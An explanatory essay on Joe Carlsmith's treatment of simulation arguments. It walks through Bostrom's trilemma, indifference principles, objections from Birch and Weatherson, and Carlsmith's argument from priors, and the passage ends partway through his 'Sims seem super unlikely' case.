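# Joe Carlsmith's "Simulation arguments": indifference, priors and the chance that we are simulated

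## Bostrom's argument and the reading Carlsmith rejects

A simulation argument is an argument for taking seriously the probability that we live inside a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known one in 2003. It rests on the idea that if advanced civilizations run enormous numbers of simulations containing people like us, then people inside simulations ("sims") may vastly outnumber people outside them ("non-sims"), and it becomes hard to see why we should think we are non-sims.

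Joe Carlsmith examined that thought in "Simulation arguments", a long essay he posted on his blog, Hands and Cities, in February 2022. Carlsmith is a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude. He was previously a senior advisor at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*. Later in 2022 he returned to the subject in the second chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022). The chapter completely rewrites the essay, keeping its central idea but stating it formally and changing some definitions.

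Both versions treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain unlikely but possible. A prior is the credence a person has before taking some piece of evidence into account. A conditional probability is the credence a person gives to one claim, supposing that another is true. Written P(A | B), it equals the credence in A and B together, divided by the credence in B. Simulation arguments quickly become confusing if the reader mistakes a conditional probability for the credence in the claim itself. A student, for example, can be almost certain that failing the exam would mean repeating the year while thinking it very unlikely that she will repeat the year.

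Most beliefs are about what the world is like, but self-locating beliefs are about where in the world one is, when it is, or which person one is. A hotel floor plan can be accurate in every detail and still not show a guest where she is if it has no "you are here" dot. Similarly, a person could know exactly how many sims and non-sims the world contains and still not know which of them she is.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

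Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) begins with two assumptions. The first is that sims can be conscious. Bostrom bases this on substrate-independence, a thesis from the philosophy of mind that experience depends on the right computational structure, whether neurons or silicon chips implement it. He needs only a weak form of the thesis, that copying a brain's computations in fine enough detail, say down to individual synapses, would produce experience. The second assumption is that a technologically mature civilization, which he calls "posthuman", would have the computing power to run vast numbers of simulations.

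Bostrom supports the second with some rough arithmetic. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the mental lives of everyone who has lived so far come to perhaps 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10⁴² operations per second using designs that engineers already understand. Even if the total is 10³⁶, such a machine could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in about a millionth of a second. Bostrom calls this an "ancestor-simulation". The estimate leaves out most of the physical environment because he supposes that the simulators would fill in distant stars and microscopic detail only as needed to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd.

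He then calculates what share of all people with human-type experiences are sims:

f_sim = f_p f_i N / (f_p f_i N + 1)

Here f_sim is the share of sims, f_p is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to technological maturity, f_i is the fraction of mature civilizations interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number of such simulations that an interested civilization runs. If a civilization contains an average of H people before it reaches maturity, it contributes on average H non-sims and f_p × f_i × N × H sims. H cancels when we divide the number of sims by the total number of sims and non-sims.

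The size of N does the work. Let only one civilization in a hundred survive, let only one in a hundred of the survivors care about ancestor-simulations, and let each of those run a mere million. The product f_p f_i N is then 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. To bring the share back down, f_p or f_i has to be tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of the following is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach technological maturity (f_p ≈ 0).
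2. Almost no mature civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_i ≈ 0).
3. Almost all people with human-type experiences are sims (f_sim ≈ 1).

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported a flaw in the formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. H cancels only if the civilizations that run simulations had about as many people before maturity as the civilizations that do not. Carlsmith gives an example in the thesis, in which a civilization of 10 people goes on to run 1,000 simulations of itself and another, of a billion people, runs none. The formula puts the share of sims at 500/501, but the true share is about 1 in 100,000.

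Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations of the two kinds of civilization do not differ by an astronomical factor. The second counts only people at a similar place in history to ours, such as those born around the dawn of the computer age. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found a mistake in the first repair. If the populations may differ by a factor of a million, the proof works only when a "significant number" of simulations means nearly a trillion per civilization, rather than the 9,900 used in the original proof. On Bostrom's own estimates, a single planet-sized computer could run a trillion ancestor-simulations in about twelve days, so the higher threshold is less of a problem than it sounds. But the correction does make the second alternative less striking, because "almost nobody runs a trillion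 simulations" is easier to believe than "almost nobody runs many". Carlsmith sets these details aside because he is concerned with what follows if the share of sims is high, however one calculates it.

### From a share to a credence

So far the argument concerns civilizations in general. To bring it home to us, Bostrom adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. Suppose that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are sims, and that we have no information making our own experiences any more or less likely than other people's to be simulated ones. Then our credence in being sims should also be x:

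Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom uses an analogy with junk DNA. Suppose 60% of people carry a genetic sequence that has no effect on anything they could notice. Someone who has never taken a DNA test should be 60% confident of carrying it. Carriers and non-carriers have different experiences, but this doesn't matter because the sequence is unrelated to those differences. Bostrom reasons the same way about sims. He thinks his indifference principle obviously covers minds with identical experiences, and that it also covers minds that are alike only in being typically human, as long as we have no information about which of them are simulated. He also points out that if almost everyone is a sim and everyone bets on being one, almost everyone wins.

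Bostrom uses the same reasoning to answer a common objection, that we might simply be an early generation living before any sims exist. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that nobody, simulated or not, can tell which generation they are in, and that if everybody guesses "very early", almost everybody will be wrong.

Bostrom defends the disjunction, the claim that at least one of the three alternatives holds, and does not conclude that we are sims. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly among the three, and on his web page *The Simulation Argument* he writes that we currently lack grounds for eliminating any of them. His FAQ notes that one can accept the simulation argument and reject the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. The stronger claim, that each of us is much more likely to be a sim than a non-sim, needs a further argument,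 and Thomas (2023), a philosopher then at Oxford, offers one.

The disjunction still constrains our credences. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, criticises the argument but sets out what it would require of us. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that alternative 1 or alternative 2 is true must give at least 0.3 to alternative 3. By the indifference principle, being a sim is almost certain given alternative 3, so she must also have a credence of roughly 0.3 or more in being a sim. She can keep that credence near zero only by being nearly sure that civilizations die out or lose interest.

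Carlsmith's essay reduces the argument to two claims. High ratio is the hypothesis that, among observers whose evidence puts them in a position like ours, sims greatly outnumber non-sims. Carlsmith admits that "like ours" is slippery, and initially applies it to anyone with more or less human, more or less 21st-century experiences. Core constraint is the claim that, if High ratio is true, we are probably sims. Anyone who accepts Core constraint therefore shouldn't believe both that High ratio is true and that we are among the few non-sims. In the thesis, Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.2 that sims outnumber non-sims by 999,999 to one. Her credence that this ratio holds and she is a non-sim can be at most one in five million.

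The philosopher David Chalmers calls anything that would make High ratio false a "sim blocker". Perhaps sims cannot be conscious, or simulating people like us takes too much computing power even for a mature civilization. Perhaps too few civilizations reach maturity, or too few of those that do choose to run such simulations. Bostrom's two assumptions are meant to rule out the first two blockers, and the other two are his alternatives 1 and 2. In these terms, Bostrom concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims.

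Most discussion then turns to disputes over the blockers. Carlsmith instead asks why anyone should accept Core constraint in the first place. He finds two quite different justifications and thinks the more natural one is wrong.

### Getting lost on the map

The justification Carlsmith rejects is what the essay calls a Type 1 argument. (His thesis uses the same label for a different kind of argument, one that relies on empirical claims about computing power.) A Type 1 argument starts from the standard story, his name for our ordinary, scientifically informed picture of the world, in which the fossils are real, there are no deceiving demons, and humanity may one day build very powerful computers. If you assume that nothing blocks the sims and draw a map of the world as you believe it to be, the map will show a small number of non-sims with 21st-century human experiences and a giant number of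 sims with such experiences. According to the argument, you cannot tell which of these people you are, and since most of them are sims, you are probably a sim.

If this worked, it would do far more than raise a skeptical possibility. Nobody can rule out being a brain in a vat, but most people give the idea a very low prior and ignore it. Bostrom wants an argument that is harder to dismiss. He describes it as first granting that "things are the way we believe they are" and then trying to show that we have empirical reasons to revise those beliefs. The Type 1 reading fits that aim well, because on that reading a person's own beliefs about the world give her reason to doubt them.

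Carlsmith tests the reading on a series of invented cases. In "Sims with random numbers", you wake up in a white room and find a 3 written on your hand. A sign from someone called Bob says that he created nine sims and one non-sim, put them all in white rooms with identical signs, and wrote on each one's hand a number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat without replacement. Nobody exists except Bob and these ten. If the sign is true, you should be about 90% confident that you are a sim. The 3 doesn't change this, since each of the ten had the same one-in-ten chance of getting it.

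Some philosophers distrust the rule of splitting credence evenly among the people one might be, and the rule has serious problems when there are infinitely many such people. Carlsmith needs only the weaker claim here that it would be odd to believe the sign and still feel confident of being the one non-sim.

In *Nine squids, one human*, the set-up is the same except that there are no numbers, and you also read on the sign that all nine sims are squid-people with tentacle arms and the non-sim is a human. You see that you have human arms. Sims still outnumber non-sims nine to one, but 90% is now a silly answer. Carlsmith thinks something close to 0% is about right, because if you were a sim, you would see tentacles.

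A high ratio of sims to non-sims therefore does not by itself show that you are probably a sim. It also matters whether the sims on the map see what you see. Carlsmith objects to Type 1 arguments on the grounds that, if we accept the standard story and deny that there are sim blockers, our situation is much more like the room with the squids than the room with the numbers.

He works towards this in steps. The case he calls Future squid sims moves the squids from Bob's rooms to our own future. Scientists have come to believe that the universe is finite and holds no intelligent life besides us, and humanity seems likely to become able to run zillions of simulations. But after considering the simulation argument, the stable world government passes a law that all simulations must be of squid-people, and everyone expects it to enforce this law. Some of these squid-people will seem to themselves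 to live early in the history of a squid civilization that has yet to run its own simulations. A human who believes all this thinks that the world contains far more sims than non-sims. She can still easily tell that she isn't a sim, because she has hands and the sims are all squid-people.

Neither Bostrom nor Chalmers claims otherwise. Both count only sims with human-type experiences as being in a position like ours. Carlsmith grants that this makes the argument more compelling at first hearing, but he denies that squid sims and human sims differ in any way that could rescue the Type 1 reading. A government might allow human sims only if they perceive the world at a noticeably lower resolution than we do, or only if they are far more attractive, entertaining and happy than any existing human. In either case, we could still tell that we are not one of those sims by looking around or in the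 mirror.

The remaining case, Flawed ancestor sims, is the closest to Bostrom's own. The government imposes no restrictions, and our descendants run many extremely detailed ancestor-simulations. They try as hard as they can to make the simulations accurate, but much of the past can't be recovered. Most of the simulated people never existed. The simulators have to guess the personalities of any real historical figures from patchy evidence, and they also have to guess at the rooms, restaurants, conversations and bookshelves.

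Carlsmith thinks the books on his shelves are a better clue to whether he is simulated than the 3 was in the room with the numbers, even though everyone has different books. His reason is that people build their standard story of the world from what they themselves can see, rather than from unspecified humans making unspecified 21st-century observations. He starts with a man named Joe in a room with the particular books now in front of him, then adds Joe's past and future, the Bay Area, California and the Earth. Somewhere in that Earth's future he places the ancestor-simulations. Since no record of the real Joe's shelves will survive, he can add that nobody in the simulations has these books. When he then asks whether he is in a simulation himself, he can see the books on his shelf, which on this story implies that he is not.

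He finds himself on the map using only his observations, without a "this is me" label next to one of the figures. The method would fail if somebody else on the map were making exactly the same observations. But even a very good ancestor-simulation would presumably not reproduce a historical person's experience exactly, and Carlsmith notes that Bostrom concedes this. Bostrom puts the maximum bandwidth of the human senses at around 10⁸ bits per second, so the number of possible one-second streams of sensation has about thirty million digits. Even if only a minute fraction of these streams could belong to a human life, a finite number of simulations is very unlikely to reproduce his by chance.

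If Carlsmith is right about this, Bostrom's answer to the early-generation objection fails for anyone who starts from the standard story. On the map, the early generation is the one with these books in it, so there is a way to tell whether we are in it. The indifference principle can still be true, but it applies only to people who have no information about which minds are simulated, and the person holding the map has some. A defender of Bostrom can reply that we are not entitled to count "no sim will ever see these books" as information, but must then explain why we may keep the claims about planet-sized computers and not that one. This is the complaint that Birch calls selective skepticism.

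None of this is evidence that Carlsmith is not a sim, and he doesn't claim it is. A sim with different books on its shelf could draw its own map, reason the same way and confidently reach a false conclusion. He imagines the reader thinking "bleh", and he basically agrees that pointing at one's bookshelf is a bad way to argue that one is not a sim. He is less sure whether pointing at one's human arms is an equally bad reply in the squid case, but he holds that we should say the same thing about both, and that a Type 1 argument works in neither case. He calls the bookshelf objection "cheatsy" and thinks it is ultimately no help against the best version of the simulation argument, which works from priors instead of a map.

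## The stronger version, built on priors

To show what is wrong with relying on a bookshelf, Carlsmith first removes every difference between the sims and the non-sim. In his example, you are a simulation scientist who has built a scanner that records the body and brain of anyone in a certain white room. The scanner can then create sims whose experiences are indistinguishable from that person's. The room contains a red button with a sign on it that you remember writing. According to the sign, a non-sim who presses the button will create nine sims with exactly her experiences, each facing the same button and sign. If a sim presses it, nothing happens, because creating more sims would take too much computing power. You walk in, planning to press the button.

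Your map of the world now shows ten people with exactly your observations, nine of them sims. You can't tell from what you observe which of them you are, so Carlsmith thinks you should be about 90% confident that you are a sim. In the thesis he raises the number of sims to a billion. He adds that he would still be uneasy if he planned to press the button only if he rolled a 1 on a ten-sided die, because he could not give a 10% chance to the button being pressed and also be nearly certain that he is not a sim.

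Suppose the scanner can't reproduce the random specks of light in a person's visual field, so each sim sees a different pattern from the non-sim. You notice a speck near the top of your visual field and, following the bookshelf reasoning, conclude that you are the non-sim, because no sim will see that speck. Then you find a note from a graduate student, who says the scanner has been fixed and now reproduces the specks too. If the bookshelf reasoning were sound, this note should take you from near certainty that you are not a sim to 90% confidence that you are. Carlsmith doubts that it should make any real difference, and it is hard to see why such trivial specks would matter so much. The books on a shelf play the same role in an ancestor-simulation as the specks do in the lab, so someone who worries about being a sim in the lab has reason to worry about ancestor-simulations too.

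You could avoid the inconsistency by refusing to worry in either case. Carlsmith calls this "indexical dogmatism", after indexical words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them. The dogmatist assumes from the start that she is the non-sim, whatever anyone else observes. If the sims will run on laptops in the office next door, she says that they will be over there, whereas she is here. She can also argue that if her button works, she is the creator of the sims and not one of them, and that if it doesn't work, she has lost her reason for worrying about sims.

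Carlsmith compares the dogmatist to someone who wakes up in a room with a sign stating that Bob created nine sims and one non-sim with identical observations, and that the reader is the non-sim. Anyone who believes the whole sign must believe that she is the non-sim and that nine other people are reading the same words, trusting them for the same reasons, and getting it wrong. Carlsmith doesn't think this is good reasoning, though he has no decisive argument against it. But he thinks the dogmatist is right to ask why she should keep the part of the story about the sims and drop the part in which she isn't one, if she started worrying only because she believed the story.

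### Trusting the computers but not the stars

Carlsmith discusses this problem in the thesis, where a Type 1 argument treats certain claims about computing power as very likely, given our evidence. These claims, which he labels Comp, include Bostrom's estimates for brains and planet-sized computers. Bostrom's argument, as most readers understand it, is Type 1.

Birch objects that Bostrom is selective about what he doubts. Bostrom needs our scientific evidence to support claims about the physical limits of computing in order to show that mature civilizations could run so many simulations. But for his indifference principle to apply, he also needs our evidence not to support anything that would tell us whether we are sims, such as the claim that we have real human hands. Yet our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers. Bostrom must give up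 one of these three claims, and Birch argues that he has no good way to do so.

Hands are not the ideal example, because a simulated person may have hands too. Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that if we are in a perfect simulation, most of our beliefs are true. But Bostrom's simulations are not perfect, because they save computing power by faking the stars. Learning that the stars are real would therefore be strong evidence against being in one.

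Carlsmith illustrates the objection with an office worker who is watching television beside his bookshelf. The government's scientific authorities, who have never misled him, announce that humanity is 99.9% likely to reach technological maturity, that the universe is finite and contains no other life, and that the stars are real. They also say that planet-sized computers will make ancestor-simulations easy to run, as long as the simulators leave out things like stars. The government will run exactly a billion of these simulations, and none of the people in them will have his books. If the man believes all of this, he will conclude that he is a non-sim in a world full of sims. To apply a Type 1 argument, he has to trust the authorities about computers but not about stars.

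Birch accepts that this kind of selective doubt could be reasonable if we had exact duplicates. A person and her duplicate have the same evidence, so being unsure which of them she is gives her no reason to doubt her picture of the world. Any difference between them would give her a reason. If bananas are a different color for the duplicate, for example, she can no longer be sure what color bananas are. Birch also considers a looser condition, that sims and non-sims have equally accurate evidence about the limits of computing, whatever else differs. The specks of light in the lab would meet this condition. Birch can therefore worry in both button cases and still deny that the worry applies to us, because we have no reason to think that simulators tell their sims the truth about physics.

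This leads to the objection that a Type 1 argument undermines itself. If we are sims, everything we know about computers comes from inside the simulation, but Bostrom's argument depends on what computers can do in the world outside it. We would then have little reason to expect our beliefs about that world to be right. Harris makes a similar point in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, while arguing that advanced civilizations would be afraid to run simulations. Harris notes that if we are simulated, our discoveries about computing resources need not match the resources devoted to our simulation.

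Carlsmith puts figures on the problem. Suppose your credence in Comp is 99% and your credence in being a sim, given Comp, is one third, as Bostrom originally suggested. Then 33% of your total credence goes to being a sim in a world where Comp is true. Suppose also that the remaining 1% all goes to being a sim in a world where Comp is false. Your credence in Comp, given that you are a sim, is then

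0.33 / (0.33 + 0.01) = 33/34,

or about 97%. You are nearly certain that, if you are simulated, you are nevertheless right about the computers outside. To bring that figure below one half, you would have to lower your credence in being a sim, given Comp, to less than 1 in 99.

Birch points out that the simulators don't have to build the powerful computers we seem to have evidence for. They only have to give us experiences that make such computers appear possible. This answers the objection that the computers running our simulation must be at least as powerful as the ones inside it. A sim can be confident only that at least one civilization was able to run at least one simulation, which is far too little to support Bostrom's argument.

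In the online appendices to his book *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably in a simulation, since that is the most likely explanation. If it isn't, in his view, the original argument applies. Carlsmith doubts that simulation is the most likely explanation, since scientists might just be wrong about computers. He also notes that the charge of selective skepticism still applies if the evidence is good.

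Birch tests a related reply by changing Bostrom's junk DNA example. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers can rely on being told the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to trust the 60%. If you do have such a reason, you shouldn't set your credence by the share of carriers alone. Either way, you don't have to be at least 60% confident that you carry it.

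A defender of Type 1 arguments could still reply that makers of ancestor-simulations might copy their own science into them, in which case many sims would be right about the computers outside. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, but he thinks one version of the argument doesn't need that assumption.

### Bertha's quiz

This version, the Type 2 argument, begins before you have seen anything. Carlsmith asks you to imagine sitting on a cloud, waiting to be born, when your guardian angel Bertha comes to test your priors. She describes a world with one non-simulated 21st century and one realistic but imperfect simulation of it, with the same number of people in each. She then shows you a photograph of Joe's bookshelf and tells you that someone called Joe will see it in this world. She asks whether he is more likely to be in the non-simulated century or the simulated one. The books look like ordinary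 21st-century ones, so you answer that the two are about equally likely. She tells you to make sure your prior reflects that.

You are then born as Joe and forget the conversation. One day the government announces that it will run a single ancestor-simulation, in which everyone's bookshelves will be lost to history. You add the simulation to the future on your map, note that it doesn't contain your books, and feel relieved. Then Bertha appears. She copies your house, friends and books onto a new sheet, draws a dotted line around them and labels it "Ancestor simulation". In their past she adds a hazy non-simulated Earth. You had been about to give your own map a credence of 70%, without considering hers. But you had agreed on the cloud that the two maps were equally likely, and both contain everything you have observed since, so your observations don't favor either map and neither can have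 a credence above 50%.

With nine simulations there are ten maps, one with Joe's books on the non-simulated Earth and one for each simulation the books might be in. All ten have the same prior and contain the same observations, so you must give them all the same credence. Those credences can't add up to more than 100%, so your credence in being Joe on the non-simulated Earth can't be more than 10%. If it is 5%, your credence in being a sim must be at least 45%, and if it is 1%, at least 9%. With a billion simulations, the most you can give to the non-simulated Earth is about one in a billion.

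Carlsmith uses a coin toss to make the same point. If a coin lands heads, God creates one person in a red jacket and nine in blue; if it lands tails, nine in red and one in blue. You wake up in a red jacket. If the coin landed heads, you know exactly which of the ten people you are, but this doesn't make heads likely. You had a one-in-ten chance of a red jacket on heads and a nine-in-ten chance on tails, so your credence in heads should fall from 50% to 10%. In the same way, Joe can use his books to find himself on his map, but they aren't evidence that his map is the right one.

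### The three conditions

The thesis replaces the cloud with probabilities. Pr is your prior, and iS and iNS are the claims that you are a sim and that you are a non-sim. iE is the claim that you have exactly the evidence you do have. O is an observer class, a set of observers to which you know you belong, and iO is the claim that you belong to it. The share of sims in O is f_sim. Carlsmith sets three conditions:

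- **Membership:** your evidence includes the fact that you belong to O. Pr(iO | iE) = 1.
- **Observer-class indifference:** if all you knew was that you belong to O and that a share x of its members are sims, your credence in being a sim would be x. Pr(iS | iO and f_sim = x) = x.
- **Admissibility:** adding the rest of your evidence doesn't change that credence. Pr(iS | iE and f_sim = x) = Pr(iS | iO and f_sim = x).

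Observer-class indifference and Admissibility together give

Pr(iS | iE and f_sim = x) = x.

On the same evidence and the same share of sims, your credence in being a non-sim is therefore 1 − x. Multiplying by your credence that the share is x gives

Pr(iNS and f_sim = x | iE) = (1 − x) × Pr(f_sim = x | iE) ≤ 1 − x.

If x is 0.9, the limit is 10%, as in Bertha's case with nine simulations. If x is close to 1, the limit is close to zero, which gives Core constraint for any observer class that meets the conditions. Carlsmith acknowledges that the derivation doesn't use Membership. He keeps it because the argument is easier to think about when you know you belong to the class.

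The core constraint is uncontroversial but uninteresting if the class is "people with exactly my experiences", because nobody has much reason to think that many such people exist. The argument matters only if the conditions hold for a broad class too. Carlsmith mainly uses the class of people who seem to themselves to live early in their civilization's history, before technological maturity.

None of the conditions involves computing power, so the argument doesn't require a sim to know anything about the computers outside. It also gives a principled reason to doubt that the stars are real. If most people in your position are sims under fake stars, then seeing stars isn't evidence that you're not a sim. You also don't have to keep trusting Comp while you doubt the stars, because you can respond to Core constraint by concluding that sims don't greatly outnumber non-sims.

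The drawback is that the argument doesn't by itself give you any particular credence in being a sim. You also need some credence that most people like you are sims, and much of the reason to take that possibility seriously is the evidence about computing power. Both objections come up again when you use that evidence to estimate how likely that possibility is.

### Does a non-sim have better evidence?

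Carlsmith grants Observer-class indifference, so the argument depends on Admissibility. He derives it from a principle he calls No update. Given that you belong to the class and that a share x of it are sims, you are just as likely to have your evidence if you are a sim as if you are a non-sim:

Pr(iE | iS and iO and f_sim = x) = Pr(iE | iNS and iO and f_sim = x).

Evidence that is equally likely whether or not you are simulated doesn't change the odds that you are. Experiences seem to be evidence of this kind. In the office worker case, the simulated governments also tell their citizens that the stars are real and that the sims are all in the future, so hearing such a broadcast is no more likely on the non-simulated planet than on any one of the billion simulated ones. If your evidence consists entirely of your experiences, Admissibility follows.

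But perhaps your evidence includes more than your experiences. Weatherson (2003) raised this possibility in *Are You a Sim?*, at the end of a broader attack on Bostrom's indifference principle. Weatherson takes the principle to be an instance of the general rule that your credence in having any property should equal the share of people who have it. This rule is plainly false of your present credences, since you may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that you do.

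The rule still fails if it is limited to properties you don't know whether you have. Weatherson imagines a perfectly rational woman called Rat, who knows that more than 90% of human-like people are sims. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings in her rocking chair. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had such an evening or a sim who hasn't. Hardly anyone has ever had such an evening, so nearly all sims are sumans, and at least 85% of human-like people are therefore sumans. By the rule, Rat should be over 90% confident that she is a sim and over 85% confident that she is a suman. She must then be at least 75% confident that she is both, and therefore that she never had the evening she remembers.

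The obvious repair is to exclude properties on which Rat has relevant information. But Weatherson shows that a purely formal restriction excludes being a sim as well as being a suman, because each can be defined in terms of the other.

He finds it more plausible to read the rule as a constraint on priors. On that reading, Rat can accept that, before she has any evidence, her credence in being a sim should match the share of sims. To get from there to her present credence, Bostrom needs all her evidence to be independent of whether she is a sim, which is in effect Admissibility. Bostrom complains on his web page, *The Simulation Argument*, that Weatherson misinterpreted the principle, but Birch notes that Bostrom agrees with him that it is reasonable only as a constraint on credences before one updates on one's evidence.

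Weatherson sees no good reason to think that Rat's evidence is independent in this way. Lacking a reason to think her evening is likelier for a human than for a sim doesn't give her a reason to think it is equally likely for both. Bertha's quiz can be read as an attempt to supply that missing reason. To treat the evening as evidence of being human, Rat would have had to expect, before she was born, that such evenings were more common among non-sims, and nothing about vodka and baseball suggests that they are.

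That answer works for Rat's experiences, but her evidence might include more than those. On externalist theories, evidence depends partly on the world outside the mind, so seeing a dagger gives a person different evidence from hallucinating one. A sim and a non-sim with the same experiences could then have different evidence, even if the sim couldn't tell. Weatherson gets a similar result from W. V. O. Quine's view that evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs, because a sim has no eyes to stimulate. On either view, a non-sim could have evidence that rules out being a sim. Weatherson concludes that Rat may be very confident that she is human even while knowing that most people like her are sims, but he doesn't claim that she must be.

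Bostrom and Chalmers reply that even good perceptual evidence can lose its force. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Bostrom argues that if nearly everyone like us is a sim, we should distrust our senses about one thing, how we are physically implemented. Chalmers compares us to a zoo visitor who sees a zebra and then learns that most zoos contain holograms. She should become less sure that she is seeing a zebra, even if she is. Carlsmith finds this plausible. If he learned that aliens had been putting most people's brains in vats while they slept, he would no longer be confident that his own was still in his skull.

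Carlsmith credits Thomas with pointing out a gap in the comparison. The visitor has learned about the holograms, but we only give some credence to the claim that most people like us are sims. Carlsmith answers that if we would be confident of being sims on the supposition that most people like us are, then most of our credence in that supposition should go to our being sims. An externalist can object that, although she would lose her evidence if she learned that most people like her were sims, she still has it while merely supposing so. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas also offers a tentative reply to Weatherson's worry.

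Carlsmith leaves the theory of evidence open. He accepts that someone can agree with him about experiences and still reject Admissibility, and that the argument works most easily for people who think evidence consists of experiences. But he thinks the button cases give us a reason to look for a theory that supports the argument. If a non-sim's evidence ruled out her being a sim, the scientist could be calm about pressing the button even when it would create a billion exact duplicates of her. Carlsmith could not be calm in her place, and he notes that Birch also seems sympathetic to the worry when the duplicates are exact.

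## How far the argument reaches and what credence it leaves

So far the argument from priors has concerned people who seem to live early in a human civilization's history. Carlsmith sees nothing special about that class, since the argument applies to any class that meets the three conditions. If we widen the class to creatures of any species that seem to live early in their civilization's history, it also includes sims that are obviously different from us.

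### The squids again

Suppose the government that allows only squid simulations announces that it will run a billion of them and switch them off before the squids reach technological maturity. The squid-people will hear their own governments announce plans to simulate some third animal. This was an easy case for someone reading a map of the world, because she has hands and the sims have tentacles. Carlsmith's best guess is that she can't believe the whole announcement, though he finds that many people's first reaction is that she can.

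You can tell that you are not a squid, but you could still be a simulated human in a world with the same structure. Consider all the worlds where animal A, on one non-simulated planet, creates a billion simulated planets of animal B, whose governments wrongly announce that they will simulate animal C. In one of these worlds, humans simulate squids. In another, lions simulate humans, whose governments announce that they will simulate squids. You would see human hands and hear the same broadcast in either world. Before you have any evidence, nothing about humans makes them likelier to be animal A than animal B, so you should give roughly equal credence to each planet you might be on. Only one of the billion and one planets is non-simulated, so your credence in the government's story should be at most about one in a billion.

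Carlsmith thinks that having hands doesn't prove you aren't a sim, even if no sim in the government's story has them. He thinks arguing that it does confuses how common your experiences are among the sims in the world the government describes with how likely you were to have those experiences as a sim before you knew which world you were in. The bookshelf objection rests on the same confusion.

Carlsmith admits that the result is counterintuitive. He would like a reason to accept the argument for ancestor-simulations and reject it for squids, but he hasn't found one. He suspects that the argument holds for both of these cases and for the specks of light in the lab, or for none of the three. He suggests that the squid case is less convincing because "one animal simulates another" gives so little detail about a world that it is hard to judge which animals are likely to be simulating and which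 simulated.

### Where the similarity runs out

Suppose the government plans to simulate humans but will put a small tag in every sim's visual field that reads "you are a sim". You see no tag. If you are a sim anyway, your simulators must have left out the tag and arranged for you to hear a false announcement about tagging. It isn't obvious that such a world is about as likely, beforehand, as one where a civilization simply tags its sims. In the squid case you could swap the animals and leave everything else alone, but here you also have to change how the simulators behave. Carlsmith says he is quite unsure whether the missing tag is strong evidence of being a non-sim.

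Nearly any two worlds match if you describe them vaguely enough, so you could make these two match by calling each a world where one group simulates another and the second group has some beliefs. But an ordinary world and a world of demons deceiving their victims also both contain observers with beliefs. If that were enough to give them equal priors, the argument would lead to general skepticism. Carlsmith concedes that judging which worlds are similar takes some taste.

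He also worries about the box-factory paradox. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want to know how likely the next cube is to have sides shorter than half a foot. Spreading credence evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2. Cubes that small have faces of less than a quarter of a square foot, so spreading credence evenly over the possible areas gives 1/4. Doing the same with volume gives 1/8. Indifference therefore gives three different probabilities for the same outcome.

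Bostrom claims that his principle avoids such paradoxes because it concerns only which observer you are. Carlsmith thinks this defence is safest when you have settled what the world is like and don't know where you are in it. The argument from priors compares different possible worlds. Suppose the government will create only sims who are far happier than anyone alive today. To judge whether you might yourself be a sim created by people more miserable than you, you need a prior for how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds, and happiness, like length, is a continuous quantity.

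Some philosophers would give up more than this. *Against Self-Location* (2024) uses Bertrand's paradox, a related puzzle, to argue that indifference about which observer you are is not an a priori principle of rationality, and that this may undermine some reasoning about the simulation hypothesis. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), mainly about probability in quantum mechanics, ends by suggesting that there is likely no way to derive rationally compelling probabilities in such cases, though it leaves the details to future work. If this is right, Bertha has no grounds for insisting on equal priors, but you would still need extremely unequal priors to escape her conclusion.

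### When numbers overwhelm priors

Suppose you think a world where humans simulate 1,000 planets of squids is ten times likelier than any one of the alternatives, in which you are on a particular one of 1,000 simulated human planets. Together, the 1,000 alternatives are still 100 times likelier than the squid world. For the squid world to be as likely as all of them combined, you would have to think it 1,000 times likelier than each one, or a billion times likelier if there were a billion simulated planets.

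For the same reason, the argument can hold even if Admissibility, the condition that the rest of your evidence doesn't change your probability of being a sim, fails badly. Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks a life as boring as hers is a million times more likely for a non-sim, because simulators would want to be entertained. If sims outnumber non-sims by a billion to one, the odds are still a thousand to one that she is a sim. Thomas also doubts that boredom is such strong evidence, since simulators might run a whole world for the sake of other people's interesting lives.

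Evidence can still be strong enough to overcome such ratios. Carlsmith can be confident that he lives on his block, even though nearly all of the world's 7.7 billion people live elsewhere. For that confidence to be justified, his experiences have to be billions of times likelier for someone on that block than for someone elsewhere. So a huge number of sims doesn't by itself settle whether we are simulated. But to be confident that she isn't simulated, a non-sim needs evidence about as good as her evidence for her own address, and a hunch about what simulators enjoy is far weaker than that.

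Carlsmith takes the reasoning about numbers further with a case he calls "Sims seem super unlikely". In this case, science indicates that the universe is finite and empty except for us, and that simulations would take more resources than any civilization could supply. The brain seems to run on quantum microtubules, each with its own free will. All humans regard simulation with a horror "professed by all babies as soon as they can think", and an asteroid will almost certainly kill everyone.

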